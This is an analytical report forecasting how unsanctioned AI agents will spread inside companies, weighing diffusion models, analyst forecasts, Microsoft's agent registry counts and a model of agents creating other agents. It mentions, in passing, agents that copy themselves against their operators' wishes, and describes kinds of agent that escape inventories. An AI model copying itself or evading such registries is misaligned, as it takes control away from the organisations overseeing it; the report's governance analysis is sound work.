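Adoption curves with very different ceilings look almost identical at the start. Suppose two firms each have 1% of employees using an unapproved agent, and use spreads purely by imitation, with q = 0.69. Use will level off at 20% of employees in the first firm and 80% in the second. After two years the shares are 3.5% and 3.9%, a difference too small for any ordinary staff survey to detect. After ten years they are 20% and 74%.

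Fitting an equation to early data with a computer doesn't solve this problem, and it adds another. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noticed in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observation, wherever that is. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and added later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%.

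The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise, so it can occur even when the model is the right one. In realistic conditions, the ceiling could come out 20% too low and q 30% too high. A forecaster who fitted a curve to early counts of agents would thus tend to predict growth that is too steep and stops too soon. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added extra parameters for six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

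There is no standard correction for estimated ceilings. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on the curve's skew. Adding 20% to every ceiling would therefore make some forecasts worse, and nobody knows yet how the curve for agents is skewed.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, recommend setting the ceiling from outside evidence, such as a survey of what people intend to buy, and using the sales data only for p and q. That is harder for unapproved agents, because employees would have to say whether they plan to break a rule.

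A firm's own history might be a better guide. In *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries*, Talukdar, Sudhir and Ainslie (2002) pooled data on many products in many countries and found that the spread of other products in a country was relatively useful for explaining how far a new one would spread there. If companies resemble countries in this way, a firm where half the staff ended up using unapproved file-sharing services should assume a higher ceiling for unapproved agents than a firm where hardly anyone did.

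All of this concerns the number of users, since the number of agents per user has no natural ceiling.

### How well analogies have forecast other products

In one of the more thorough tests of the method, Goodwin and colleagues (2013) estimated p and q for each of 23 electronic products launched in the United States before 1995, using data up to that year. They then used these estimates to forecast annual sales of 21 later products, including smartphones, digital cameras and DVD players. An error of 50% means the forecast for a typical year missed by half of the product's average annual sales.

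| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| Best single analogy, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 analogies | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
| One product chosen at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 69% and 103% |

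Goodwin and colleagues found that forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on one picked at random. They scored similarity on 13 features, such as price, portability and usefulness to a small business, so careless selection doesn't explain the result. Averaging several products helped, but using more than five or six added little. This is a reason to compare agents with both software robots and chatbots rather than spend too long arguing over which they resemble more.

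The published averages did worst, which is a reason to doubt p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, since they are also published averages, from an even broader mix of products. The results were poor partly because q has risen over time. Forecasts based on the older products' features underestimated q by an average of 0.26. Adding 0.26 to the textbook q of 0.38 would raise the three-year share from 15% to 22%.

An error of about 50% is no worse than companies usually manage. Goodwin and colleagues mention a 1967 study of 16 firms whose forecasts for new consumer products were off by 49% on average. But their own test took each new product's ceiling from its actual sales, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Nobody knows the ceiling for agents, so the errors are likely to be larger. The test covered yearly sales, though, which vary more than a running total does.

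### Failed technologies leave no curve

Nearly every published growth curve is for something that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues studied only successful products, partly because data on failures are harder to get. Lilien and colleagues call the result a "success bias". A forecast based on these curves will look favourable for any new product, even one that is about to fail.

Michelfelder and Morrin cite estimates that between 33% and 60% of new products fail, or even more. Applied to the textbook curve, those rates would cut the expected share after three years from 15% to between 6% and 10%. A single product is unlikely to land in that range, because it will be near 15% if it succeeds and near zero if it fails, but the average is still the right number for someone who has to budget before knowing the outcome.

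The allowance for failure should be smaller for agents, since they have already passed the stage at which many products fail. Millions of lines of code and much office work now depend on them, and models are improving quickly. Individual agents can still fall out of fashion, as OpenClaw may have done after April 2026, so a forecast for one product needs a much larger allowance than a forecast for agents as a whole.

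The history of shadow IT has a similar bias. Vendors counted the cloud services that appeared in company networks, but nobody kept a comparable record of the kinds of unapproved tools that employees tried and abandoned in those years. The vendors also started counting late. Skyhigh's first average, in 2013, was already 545 services per company, so the slow early years are missing. Goodwin and colleagues note that forecasters can greatly underestimate how long a product takes to reach its peak when the beginning of its curve is missing.

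### What Gartner and IDC predict

In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that an average global Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. A ten-thousandfold increase over three years is 13.3 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. The dates could be as little as two years apart or as much as four, which gives doubling times between 1.8 and 3.6 months.

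At this rate, the index used above would rise from 100 to 1,000,000 in three years, whereas the precedents would take it to between 230 and 970. For a company with 15 agents in 2025, the precedents imply between about 35 and 145 by 2028. The two projections differ by a factor of at least 1,000, which is too large a gap to settle by averaging them.

The figure of 150,000 agents isn't absurd in itself for a company with 100,000 employees, since it amounts to one and a half each. Plenty of office workers could have two or three if every saved set of instructions with access to a folder counts as an agent. Employees at such a company have surely made far more than 150,000 spreadsheets.

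The starting figure is more questionable. Fifteen agents in a company of that size sounds like a count of official projects, while 150,000 almost certainly includes agents made by individual staff. If so, part of the growth comes from a change in what is counted. If the average company really had 1,500 agents in 2025, including those made by individual staff, growth to 150,000 would be a hundredfold and the doubling time would be 5.4 months. That would still be very fast, but the doubling time would be twice as long as the headline figures imply.

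Even if Gartner is right, growth can't continue at this pace for long after 2028 unless its source changes. In a company of 100,000 people, going from 15 users to everyone takes 12.7 doublings, so almost all of the predicted growth could come from new users with one agent each. After that, the number of agents could rise only if each person used more of them.

The other forecasts count different things, and they are just as short on method.

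| Forecast | What it counts | Implied growth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: under 15 in 2025, over 150,000 by 2028 | Agents in use at an average global Fortune 500 company, approved or not | Doubling every 2.7 months | None given |
| IDC: 1.3 billion by 2028 | Agents in circulation | None without a starting count | None in the article that reports it |
| Gartner: 41% in 2022, 75% by 2027 | Employees who get or make technology outside IT's view | Similar to a household product | None in the paper that reports it |
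| Gartner: 40% by 2027 | Enterprises that demote or decommission autonomous agents | Not a growth forecast | None given |

*Mind the gap* (Chambers, 2026) reports that IDC, another research firm, predicts 1.3 billion agents by 2028. This is compatible with Gartner's number, since 500 companies with 150,000 agents each would have 75 million, about 6% of IDC's total. This agreement is weak support, because the two firms may have relied on similar evidence or similar enthusiasm. Neither forecast separates unsanctioned agents from approved ones, so neither can replace a forecast of unsanctioned agents. If the unsanctioned share stayed constant, though, both groups would grow at the same rate.

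Gartner's prediction about employees is much less dramatic. Canale and Soulis cite press reports that Gartner expects the share of employees who "acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's visibility" to rise from 41% in 2022 to 75% by 2027. An imitation-only curve with a ceiling of 100% passes through both points if q is about 0.29, close to the averages for household products. The definition covers any technology, including a home-made spreadsheet, so the prediction is weak evidence about agents in particular. But it shows that forecasts of users and forecasts of tools can differ widely even when they come from the same firm.

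### Would cancellations slow the growth?

In June 2025, Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents exposed gaps in how they governed the agents.

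The number is the same in both forecasts, but it is a share of projects in the first and a share of companies in the second. A company that shut down one agent and kept 5,000 would count towards the second forecast. A company that only made an agent ask permission before acting would presumably count too, since that demotes the agent without removing it.

Removing agents once only delays growth, unless it also changes how quickly people make new ones. In an extreme case, firms might remove 40% of all their agents in a single day. The number would recover in 16 months if it doubled every 22 months, in eight months if it doubled every 11, and in two months at Gartner's rate.

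Cancellations would probably affect unapproved agents least. A company can cancel a project only if it knows about it, and an agent that an employee set up alone has no budget to cut. Max Goss, a Gartner analyst, argues in the April announcement that employees who can't do their work in approved tools will probably go around the controls and use shadow AI. If he is right, employees will replace some of the cancelled official projects with unapproved agents.

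### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about office technology have a mixed record. Gartner's 2018 forecast of spending on software robots allowed for slower growth and was only about 8% too low. Deloitte's prediction that these robots would soon be almost universal assumed steady adoption and was wrong. Nobody can properly score Gartner's 75% forecast until 2027, and then only with a survey that asks the same question as the 2022 survey.

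Gartner's forecast requires the number of agents to multiply by more than 21 every year for three years. Revenue from software robots, one of the fastest-growing of the older series, multiplied by 1.6 a year at its fastest. One supplier, UiPath, grew sevenfold, but only for one year. The number of exposed copies of OpenClaw grew faster than Gartner's forecast rate for about three months and then declined.

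The older technologies may be a poor guide because a person had to buy, install or program each of those tools, while making an agent can take a few minutes. The upper half of the 230 to 970 range therefore deserves more weight than the lower half, and a result well above 970 is possible. But this difference does not justify planning around a doubling every 2.7 months, a rate based on a press release.

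If the average large company had 15 agents at the end of 2025, it would have about 320 by the end of 2026 on Gartner's path, and between 22 and 32 if it followed the precedents. By the end of 2027, it would have 7,000 on Gartner's path and between 32 and 68 on the precedents. Companies could therefore tell the paths apart well before 2028 with one careful count at the end of 2026, if it used the same definition of an agent as the year before.

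## Does building agents inside existing software break the precedent?

An employee can now make an agent in a few minutes inside office software that the firm already pays for. Most of the methods vendors used to count shadow IT don't work on these agents, and the ease of making them probably gets people using agents sooner than the older adoption curves suggest. It is less clear that this makes the number of agents grow much faster for long. Microsoft's registry of workplace agents grew by just over 30% in one quarter of 2026, a doubling time of about eight months, but part of that growth probably came from firms listing agents they already had.

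### Making an agent without leaving the office suite

Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office suite, has a feature called Agent Builder. Microsoft's *Create an agent in Copilot Chat* describes it as designed for business users with no programming experience.

Suppose colleagues keep asking a buyer in the purchasing department when supplier contracts expire. The buyer opens the Copilot app, selects "New Agent" and describes an agent that answers questions about the department's contracts and points out any that expire within 60 days. Agent Builder asks a few questions about how the agent should work. The buyer adds the department's contracts folder, tests the agent and selects "Create". According to Microsoft's *Build your first agent with Agent Builder*, the buyer can then keep the agent private or share it with particular people, groups or the whole organisation. Microsoft tells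 staff that all this takes "just a few minutes".

The agent can use public websites and files in SharePoint, the suite's document-sharing system. If the buyer has a paid Copilot licence, the agent can also use Teams chats and Outlook emails, as Microsoft explains in its instructions on knowledge sources.

Some of the things people build this way are barely agents. Those made in Agent Builder have only a subset of Copilot's own functions. The buyer's agent looks things up and answers questions, which arguably makes it closer to a chatbot than to a program that acts through tools in a loop. Microsoft's beginner's guide mentions others that do more, such as monitoring shared inboxes and creating nightly reports. Microsoft's totals include both kinds.

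In 2015, an employee who wanted an unapproved tool usually had to take several steps that somebody else might notice, but building an agent in the office suite requires none of them.

| Step in classic shadow IT | Where it could show up | Agent built in the office suite |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vendor | Procurement or legal review | The firm already has a contract |
| Paying | Invoices or expense claims | The existing licence covers it |
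| Installing | Software inventory | There is nothing to install |
| Opening an account | Sign-on records, network logs | The employee uses an existing login |

The firm's network still logs the agents' traffic, but that traffic goes to Microsoft, as the firm's email and documents do. A firm could go from no agents to 1,000 without raising the kind of service count that Netskope and Skyhigh published. The agents wouldn't show up in Zylo's spending records either.

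Usage-based billing may be bringing back one of these checkpoints. Duprey (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* that Microsoft is adding usage charges to its per-user charges, and that the number of Copilot customers using credits under this kind of billing grew by more than 75% in a quarter. A large bill gives the finance department a reason to ask whose agent ran it up, but agents that run up only small bills will still go unnoticed, even if they do damage.

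IT departments sometimes encourage staff to build agents. The Union County government's help desk page *Build your own agent with Microsoft 365 Copilot* takes staff through the steps. It is unclear whether agents built this way count as unsanctioned, so building agents into existing software has a clearer effect on the number of ungoverned agents than on the number of unsanctioned ones.

### The argument for a break

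In the Bass model of adoption, the coefficient p measures outside influence and q measures imitation. A tool that appears in everyone's office software needs no colleague to recommend it, so building agents into that software should raise p. The table compares the textbook p of 0.03 with a p of 0.10, keeping q at 0.38. The higher value is illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a built-in agent tool.

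| Years after launch | Share of eventual adopters, p = 0.03 | Share of eventual adopters, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 15% | 40% |
| 5 | 33% | 68% |
| 10 | 81% | 96% |

After three years, the higher p gives 2.7 times as many users, so a firm that had planned its oversight for 15% would be badly unprepared. That multiple shrinks with time, because p affects when people adopt but not how many eventually do. With the higher p, half of the eventual adopters have the tool after 3.7 years instead of 6.6.

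A higher p also means slower percentage growth later. Between the second and fifth years, the number of users grows 3.9-fold with the textbook value of p but only 2.7-fold with the higher one. If embedding has already brought in many of the people who will ever build an agent, a forecaster should start from a higher number of users today and expect a smaller percentage increase.

Embedding could have a larger effect on the number of agents per user, which p doesn't cover. Someone who can make an agent in five minutes may make one for every project.

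### Does the tool really reach everyone at once?

Access to the full version of Copilot is still spreading. On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported over 450 million paid business seats for its office suite but only 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3%. The number of paid Copilot seats passed 20 million by April and 30 million by July. These figures understate how many people can use some version of the tool, because people without a paid Copilot seat can build simpler agents, but most office workers can't yet build an agent that reads their email.

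A single firm can give its employees access almost overnight. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the accounting firm EY had deployed a bundle including Copilot to 400,000 employees. It also said that customers used to need months after deployment to get more than 80% of their users active each month, and now need days. If reaching 80% took 30 days and nobody copied anybody else, p would be about 20 a year, roughly 200 times the illustrative value.

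That calculation describes opening Copilot at least once a month, perhaps on a manager's instructions, which is much easier than building an agent. It does show that older consumer products are a poor guide to the spread of software that an employer switches on for everyone, since a dishwasher manufacturer could not reach 400,000 kitchens with a single sale.

Some people now use agents without choosing to. According to Microsoft (2026), "Agent Mode" became the default for Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in April. Building agents into software this way could lead nearly all Copilot users to use them without increasing the number of agents that employees build themselves.

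### Earlier tools that came inside approved software

Firms have given ordinary office workers building tools before. Lotus 1-2-3, the dominant spreadsheet of the 1980s, let users save a series of keystrokes as a "macro" and replay it. Lotus Notes, released in 1989, let staff set up shared databases, and SharePoint later let them create sites for documents and lists. Office workers use Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of low-code tools, to build forms, apps and automated workflows. Copilot Studio, the more advanced of Microsoft's two agent-building tools for office staff, grew out of the Power Platform's chatbot builder.

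Employees could build things with these tools without a new purchase each time, so what they built was hard to count, and good figures for how much they abandoned are hard to find. Monthly user numbers don't provide this information, because they include someone who fills in a holiday request on a colleague's app as well as the colleague who built it.

The older evidence suggests that embedding leads more people to use tools than to build them. Most timesharing users did no programming, even though their companies gave them the means. In Deloitte's survey, few of the firms that were automating had staff outside IT building automations with approved low-code tools.

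These cases are weak evidence against a break from precedent, because macros and low-code apps still required some technical skill. Most people who have used a spreadsheet have never written a macro, but many could describe a task in a sentence. Plain-language instructions may therefore increase the number of people who could build agents, while putting the tools inside existing software gets them started sooner. We can't separate the two effects using these precedents, because no earlier tool combined them.

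SharePoint sites show how quickly things can multiply when people create them as a by-product of other work. On the April call, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described "millions of SharePoint sites added each day". Even two million a day would be 730 million a year, or about 1.6 for every paid seat in the office suite. People didn't deliberately design most of these sites, since Microsoft's chat program, Teams, creates one whenever someone sets up a new team. If every new project workspace came with its own agent, agents could soon outnumber employees even if few people had set out to build one.

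Embedding agents in existing software probably also lowers the rate at which companies retire them. The number of SaaS subscriptions fell after 2022 because finance departments looked for subscriptions to cancel. An agent covered by an existing licence has no renewal date of its own, so no one has to decide whether it is still worth having.

A small difference in the rate at which a firm retires agents can make a large difference to how many it has years later. If staff build 20 agents a month and retire 5% of the existing ones each month, the firm will have about 180 agents after a year, 380 after five years and eventually 400. If they retire 1%, it will have about 230 after a year, 910 after five years and eventually 2,000. The firm would see little difference in the first year, when it would be deciding whether to adopt a clean-up policy.

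### What Microsoft's agent counts show

The best-known figure is that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder in November 2025. It comes from Microsoft's usage records, not managers' guesses. But Microsoft counts an agent as active if it is in production and either one person used it or it ran by itself once in the previous 28 days. A company with 100,000 employees could qualify with a couple of agents that people used once.

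By April 2026 the share was nearly 90%, too close to 100% to give a useful doubling time. It also doesn't distinguish approved agents from unsanctioned ones, and some of these companies must have built their agents in official projects.

Counts of agents are more useful, although Microsoft has changed what it counts.

| Period | Number of agents | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | over 1 million | Created in the quarter |
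| Year to June 2025 | 3 million | Created with SharePoint and Copilot Studio |
| April 2026 | "tens of millions" | Managed in Agent 365 |
| July 2026 | nearly 40 million | Registered in Agent 365 |
| October 2026 | over 50 million | Registered in Agent 365 |

The early figures show rapid growth that soon slowed. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q3 FY 2025 Earnings Beat* reports that people created a million agents in early 2025, 130% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about 430,000 in the previous quarter. CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025* gives a total of 3 million for the fiscal year. If both sources count the same kinds of agent, that leaves about 1.6 million for the fiscal year's first and last quarters combined. The number created in the last quarter was then at most about 57% higher than in the quarter before, and the increase was smaller if people created many agents in the first quarter.

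Agent 365 is a Microsoft product that gives administrators a list of their organisation's agents and controls for managing them. It went on general sale in May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since then. But Nadella had told investors on 29 April, before the launch, that companies were already managing tens of millions of agents in Agent 365. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so the increase since April is probably 30 million or less.

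It would be an even worse mistake to calculate a growth rate from the 3 million agents in 2025 and the 50 million in 2026, which would imply a doubling every four months. The 3 million are agents that customers created in one year with two tools, whereas the 50 million in the registry also include ready-made agents from Microsoft and its partners, and agents from other platforms.

The only direct figure for the registry's growth comes from Nadella, quoted by Duprey, who said in October that the number was up by over 30% in a quarter. At 30% a quarter, the number doubles every 3 × ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 7.9 months. If the number of unapproved agents grew at that rate, the index, which is 100 at the end of 2026, would reach about 2,300 three years later. The cloud precedents gave 230 to 970, and Gartner's forecast for large companies implied a million.

 

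One quarter is weak evidence, and a registry can grow when nobody builds anything. A firm might have 300 agents in Microsoft's tools and 100 in a sales platform that it hasn't connected to Agent 365. When an administrator connects the sales platform, the registry grows from 300 agents to 400 in an afternoon. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) scheduled the general release of the feature that connects other platforms for July 2026, the first month of the quarter in which the registry grew by 30%.

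New customers have the same effect, because they bring their existing agents with them. If the number of companies in the registry rose by 10% that quarter, the average number of agents per company rose by only 18%. Its doubling time would then be just over 12 months, close to the 11 months in the faster of the two cloud-based scenarios. Microsoft describes the number of companies only as "tens of thousands", so the correction could be larger or smaller.

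The registry is another reason to doubt Gartner's starting point of fewer than 15 agents at an average Fortune 500 company in 2025. Fifty million agents spread over 20,000 to 100,000 companies averages 500 to 2,500 per company. Microsoft also told investors in July that Levi Strauss was bringing more than 1,000 agents onto one platform. These figures are hard to reconcile with fewer than 15 a year earlier unless Gartner was counting something much narrower.

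### Did 40% of business applications get agents?

Many companies besides Microsoft are putting agents into their products. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. That is at least an eightfold rise in 16 months, or a doubling about every five months. However, the same announcement also gives the forecast as "up to 40%", which even 10% would satisfy.

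There is no good public measurement to check the forecast against, even with only weeks of 2026 left. *AI Agent Adoption 2026* (2026), a collection of statistics from the marketing company Digital Applied, says Gartner found that 80% of applications shipped or updated in early 2026 contained an agent, up from 33% in 2024. The 80% shouldn't count as evidence that Gartner was right, because the 33% contradicts Gartner's own figure of less than 5% for 2025, and Digital Applied elsewhere describes the 80% as a prediction for the end of 2026.

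Any score would also depend on what counts as an agent. Gartner distinguishes agents from assistants, which rely on a person's input and don't operate independently, and calls confusing the two "agentwashing". Software companies have an incentive to call an assistant an agent, so a count based on their product descriptions would probably make the forecast look better than it was.

Surveys of companies can't settle this question because they count organisations rather than applications. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, and 75% said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only months later, Gartner put the share of applications with agents below 5%.

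One survey suggests that building agents into existing software may not be enough to spread them. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Small firms buy much of the same office software as large ones, so if built-in tools were enough, their share should have risen too. But the survey could miss unsanctioned agents, because respondents may not know what their staff are building, and a few homemade agents would hardly count as "scaling".

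### The case that embedding makes agents easier to count

Building agents inside existing software removes several old checkpoints but adds a new one, because the platform vendor can list the agents people build there. IT departments had no complete list of their spreadsheet macros. Microsoft advertises Agent 365 as a way to manage all of an organisation's agents, wherever people built or acquired them.

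Microsoft's documentation for administrators describes a registry that lists each agent's publisher and owner, and includes agents that only their creators use. Administrators can also set rules that flag problems automatically. For published agents in a single office suite, the undercount ratio could fall close to one, compared with at least ten for cloud services.

This is a good reason to think that embedded agents will be less hidden than classic shadow IT. It could also give forecasters a monthly count of existing agents, which they lacked for older technologies. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* recommends starting with an inventory and giving every agent a human sponsor. It acknowledges that business units often create agents without central oversight. The advice is sensible, although Microsoft sells the product that counts the agents.

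A registered agent is available in a company's catalogue, but that doesn't mean anyone has approved it, checked its access or used it recently. The 50 million figure therefore doesn't measure how many agents are unsanctioned or how many are active.

The registry also misses several kinds of agent:

- **Unfinished agents.** Administrators can see drafts from Copilot Studio, but not those from Agent Builder, SharePoint or Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers.
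- **Agents on unconnected platforms.** An administrator has to connect an outside platform such as Salesforce before its agents appear, which means somebody has to know that staff are using it.
- **Many agents on employees' own machines.** WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations* reprints Microsoft's launch announcement, in which detection on Windows devices began with OpenClaw alone, with GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code to follow. Microsoft announced wider detection in November, but a short homemade script will be harder to recognise than a well-known product.

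In *Microsoft Agent 365*, a May 2026 list of the product's limitations, the consultant Heil also warned that autonomous agents and older Copilot Studio agents fell outside its controls. Microsoft may have closed some of those gaps since then.

Agents built with approved tools are thus the easiest to list, and those that most resemble classic shadow IT are the hardest. A firm that watches only its registry could see steady, well-documented growth and miss a developer running 91 agents from a laptop.

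## Does it break the precedent when agents create other agents?

In every earlier form of shadow IT, a person had to buy, install or build each tool, so the number of tools depended on the number of people. Agents that create other agents could end that dependence. Canale and Soulis have worked out the condition under which unapproved tools would multiply without limit, but they know of no measurement of the rate that determines whether a firm meets it. Agents often start other agents, though most documented cases are temporary helpers that stop when the task is done. Even if unapproved agents multiplied without limit, they could still spread more slowly than cloud services did.

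### Three kinds of spawning

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to find out why the weekly sales report is wrong. The agent might start three helpers, one to read the database, one to check the formulas and one to search old emails. Each helper gets its own instructions, sends back an answer and stops. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found five that could start helpers. One of them, Google's Gemini CLI, gives each helper a limited number of turns and a deadline, then one last turn to report what it found.

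The agent might also write a script that corrects the report and schedule it to run every Monday. The script remains after the agent has finished, and the IT department probably doesn't know about it. Canale and Soulis call such leftovers artifacts, a term that also covers automations, software packages and the connectors (MCP servers) that give agents access to tools. An ordinary script can't create anything it wasn't written to create, so 1,000 of them would be hard for a firm to manage but wouldn't multiply on their own.

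A third possibility is that the Monday job calls a language model and gives it tools to fix whatever has gone wrong that week, which makes the job an agent. It could write more scripts or schedule more agents without being asked, and only artifacts of this kind can keep the total growing without people.

Agents can start many helper agents without increasing the number of lasting agents. *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes an unattended agent that has done most of the maintenance on a developer's code since June. Five times a day, it reads the bug reports and proposed changes in nine repositories and hands each task to a helper. If each run produced four tasks, the agent would start about 600 helpers a month, but there would still be only one lasting agent at the end of the month.

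Saved definitions of helpers are harder to classify. Each is a file that describes a specialised helper, such as a code reviewer, which an agent can start when needed. The file lasts but does nothing by itself. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 of these files in 131 code repositories, with a median of two per repository. None of the repositories used a feature that lets helpers keep a memory between sessions, so these helpers started afresh each time.

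Agents that copy themselves against their operators' wishes are a separate problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places it at the limit of what the organisations deploying agents can address.

### How many agents searched for enzymes?

A large search Anthropic ran in 2026 shows how much a count depends on which of these things it includes. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the result in September. The researchers gave the agents a single brief to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours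 and 949 agent sessions.

The search described in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, used 949 agent sessions in 21.5 hours but may well have left no lasting agents behind. Its reported output was 19 reports for people to read, which can't start other agents. None of the agents were unsanctioned, since Anthropic's own scientists ran the search. Counting every session as an agent would imply a doubling every 2.2 hours, much faster than the growth Gartner forecast, but the sessions did not all have to be running at once. The preprint calls the searchers "Claude Code instances", which is probably a better term than "agents" when forecasting how many agents will exist at a given time.

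*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes another large team, in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's staff decided in advance that one agent would lead and 999 would help, so the team didn't involve spawning. The number of agents can also depend on the legal definition. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts as an agent any agent that another agent created, and also any system of several agents acting together. Under that definition, the Fermat team could count as 1,000 agents, as one agent, or as 1,001 if the team is counted along with its members.

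Even with temporary helpers, many more are created than run at the same time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) tested three coding agents on long programming tasks. As the tasks got harder, the average number of helpers created per task rose from about 16 to 68, while the average peak number running at once rose only from 6 to 22. A firm that logged every start would therefore count roughly three times as many helpers per task as were running at the peak.

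### The compounding model

Canale and Soulis begin with classic shadow IT, in which only people add tools:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + κA(t)

S(t) is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and A(t) is the number of employees who adopt such tools. Each adopter adds κ (kappa) tools a month. The retirement rate, δ (delta), is the share of existing tools that the firm removes or people abandon each month.

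Suppose all 1,000 employees at a firm are adopters, each adds a tool every 20 months (κ = 0.05), and 5% of tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05). Employees then add 50 tools a month. Once there are 1,000 tools, 50 also disappear each month, so the stock stops growing. With N employees, it always settles at κN/δ.

The version for agents has an extra term:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

X(t) is the stock of unapproved artifacts, and A(t) is now the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees creates ρ (rho) artifacts a month with the agent's help. A share φ (phi) of all artifacts are agents, and each of those creates σ (sigma) artifacts a month with no human involved. The average existing artifact therefore produces σφ new artifacts a month.

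If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock settles at ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger, existing artifacts create new ones faster than old ones disappear, and the stock grows by a steady percentage indefinitely. It would keep growing even if every employee stopped using agents.

The same threshold applies to an epidemic. An artifact lasts 1/δ months on average, so an agentic one creates σ/δ artifacts over its life, of which σφ/δ are agents. Each generation of agents is larger than the last if σφ/δ is above one, and smaller if it is below one.

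### What the illustrative numbers imply

Canale and Soulis chose their numbers to show how the model behaves, not to describe any real firm. They set ρ at 0.5, so each agent user creates an artifact every two months. In their example, half of employees use an unapproved agent after seven months and 70% after a year. With a retirement rate of 15% a month, the stock settles at 10 artifacts per employee, which implies a σφ of 0.10, since 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10. They describe this stock as ten times the classic level, which fits a κ of 0.05 and a δ of 0.05.

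Running the two equations forward from zero gives these stocks per employee:

| Time | Classic shadow IT, δ = 0.05 | With agents, δ = 0.15 | With agents, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 4.9 | 11 |
| 3 years | 0.7 | 7.0 | 28 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 9.1 | 112 |
| Eventually | 1 | 10 | No limit |

In the last column, σφ exceeds δ by 0.05, so the stock eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.05 = 14 months. That is slower than Cisco's doubtful cloud series, which doubled in 11 months. Three years of growth at 5% a month would take the index used for the earlier forecasts from 100 to about 580, within the range of 230 to 970 that the older technologies gave. This example therefore breaks the precedent by removing the ceiling on the stock, but not by making it grow faster. Growth could also be faster than the precedent if σφ were much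 higher. At 0.30, with the same retirement rate, the stock would eventually double every three months.

The ceiling also has less effect at first. At the firm with the 15% retirement rate, the stock grows 2.5-fold in the second year, doubling in nine months, because people are still adopting agents, but it will eventually level off. A firm can't tell from a year of fast growth which column it is in, and by the time the difference is obvious, the firm without a ceiling has several times as many artifacts to deal with.

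Reproduction can greatly increase the stock of artifacts even below the threshold. Without it, the firm with the 15% retirement rate would settle at 3.3 artifacts per employee instead of 10. A firm with no reproduction and a retirement rate of only 5% a month would follow the same path to 10. The stock depends on the difference between δ and σφ, so no one can tell from a count alone whether agents are reproducing or the firm is just slow to retire artifacts.

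### Agents do make it easier to build tools

There is reasonably good evidence that people with agents create more tools than people without them, so ρ is probably larger than κ. Canale and Soulis cite a press report of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost a third of respondents worked somewhere that had decided against buying software because coding agents could build it in-house. They also cite one experiment in which AI help made programmers 55.8% faster at a well-defined task, and another in which it made experienced developers 19% slower on mature software they were maintaining. Building a small tool for one's own use is much more like the well-defined task, and agents have since become far better at both kinds of work. However, the assumption that ρ is ten times κ is a guess.

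The best data come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 publicly available agent tools on 19,388 MCP servers. For each server, Stein looked for signs from the first 30 days that an AI coding agent had helped write it, such as a credit in the record of changes. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share written with an agent's help is probably higher, because many people don't label code that an agent wrote.

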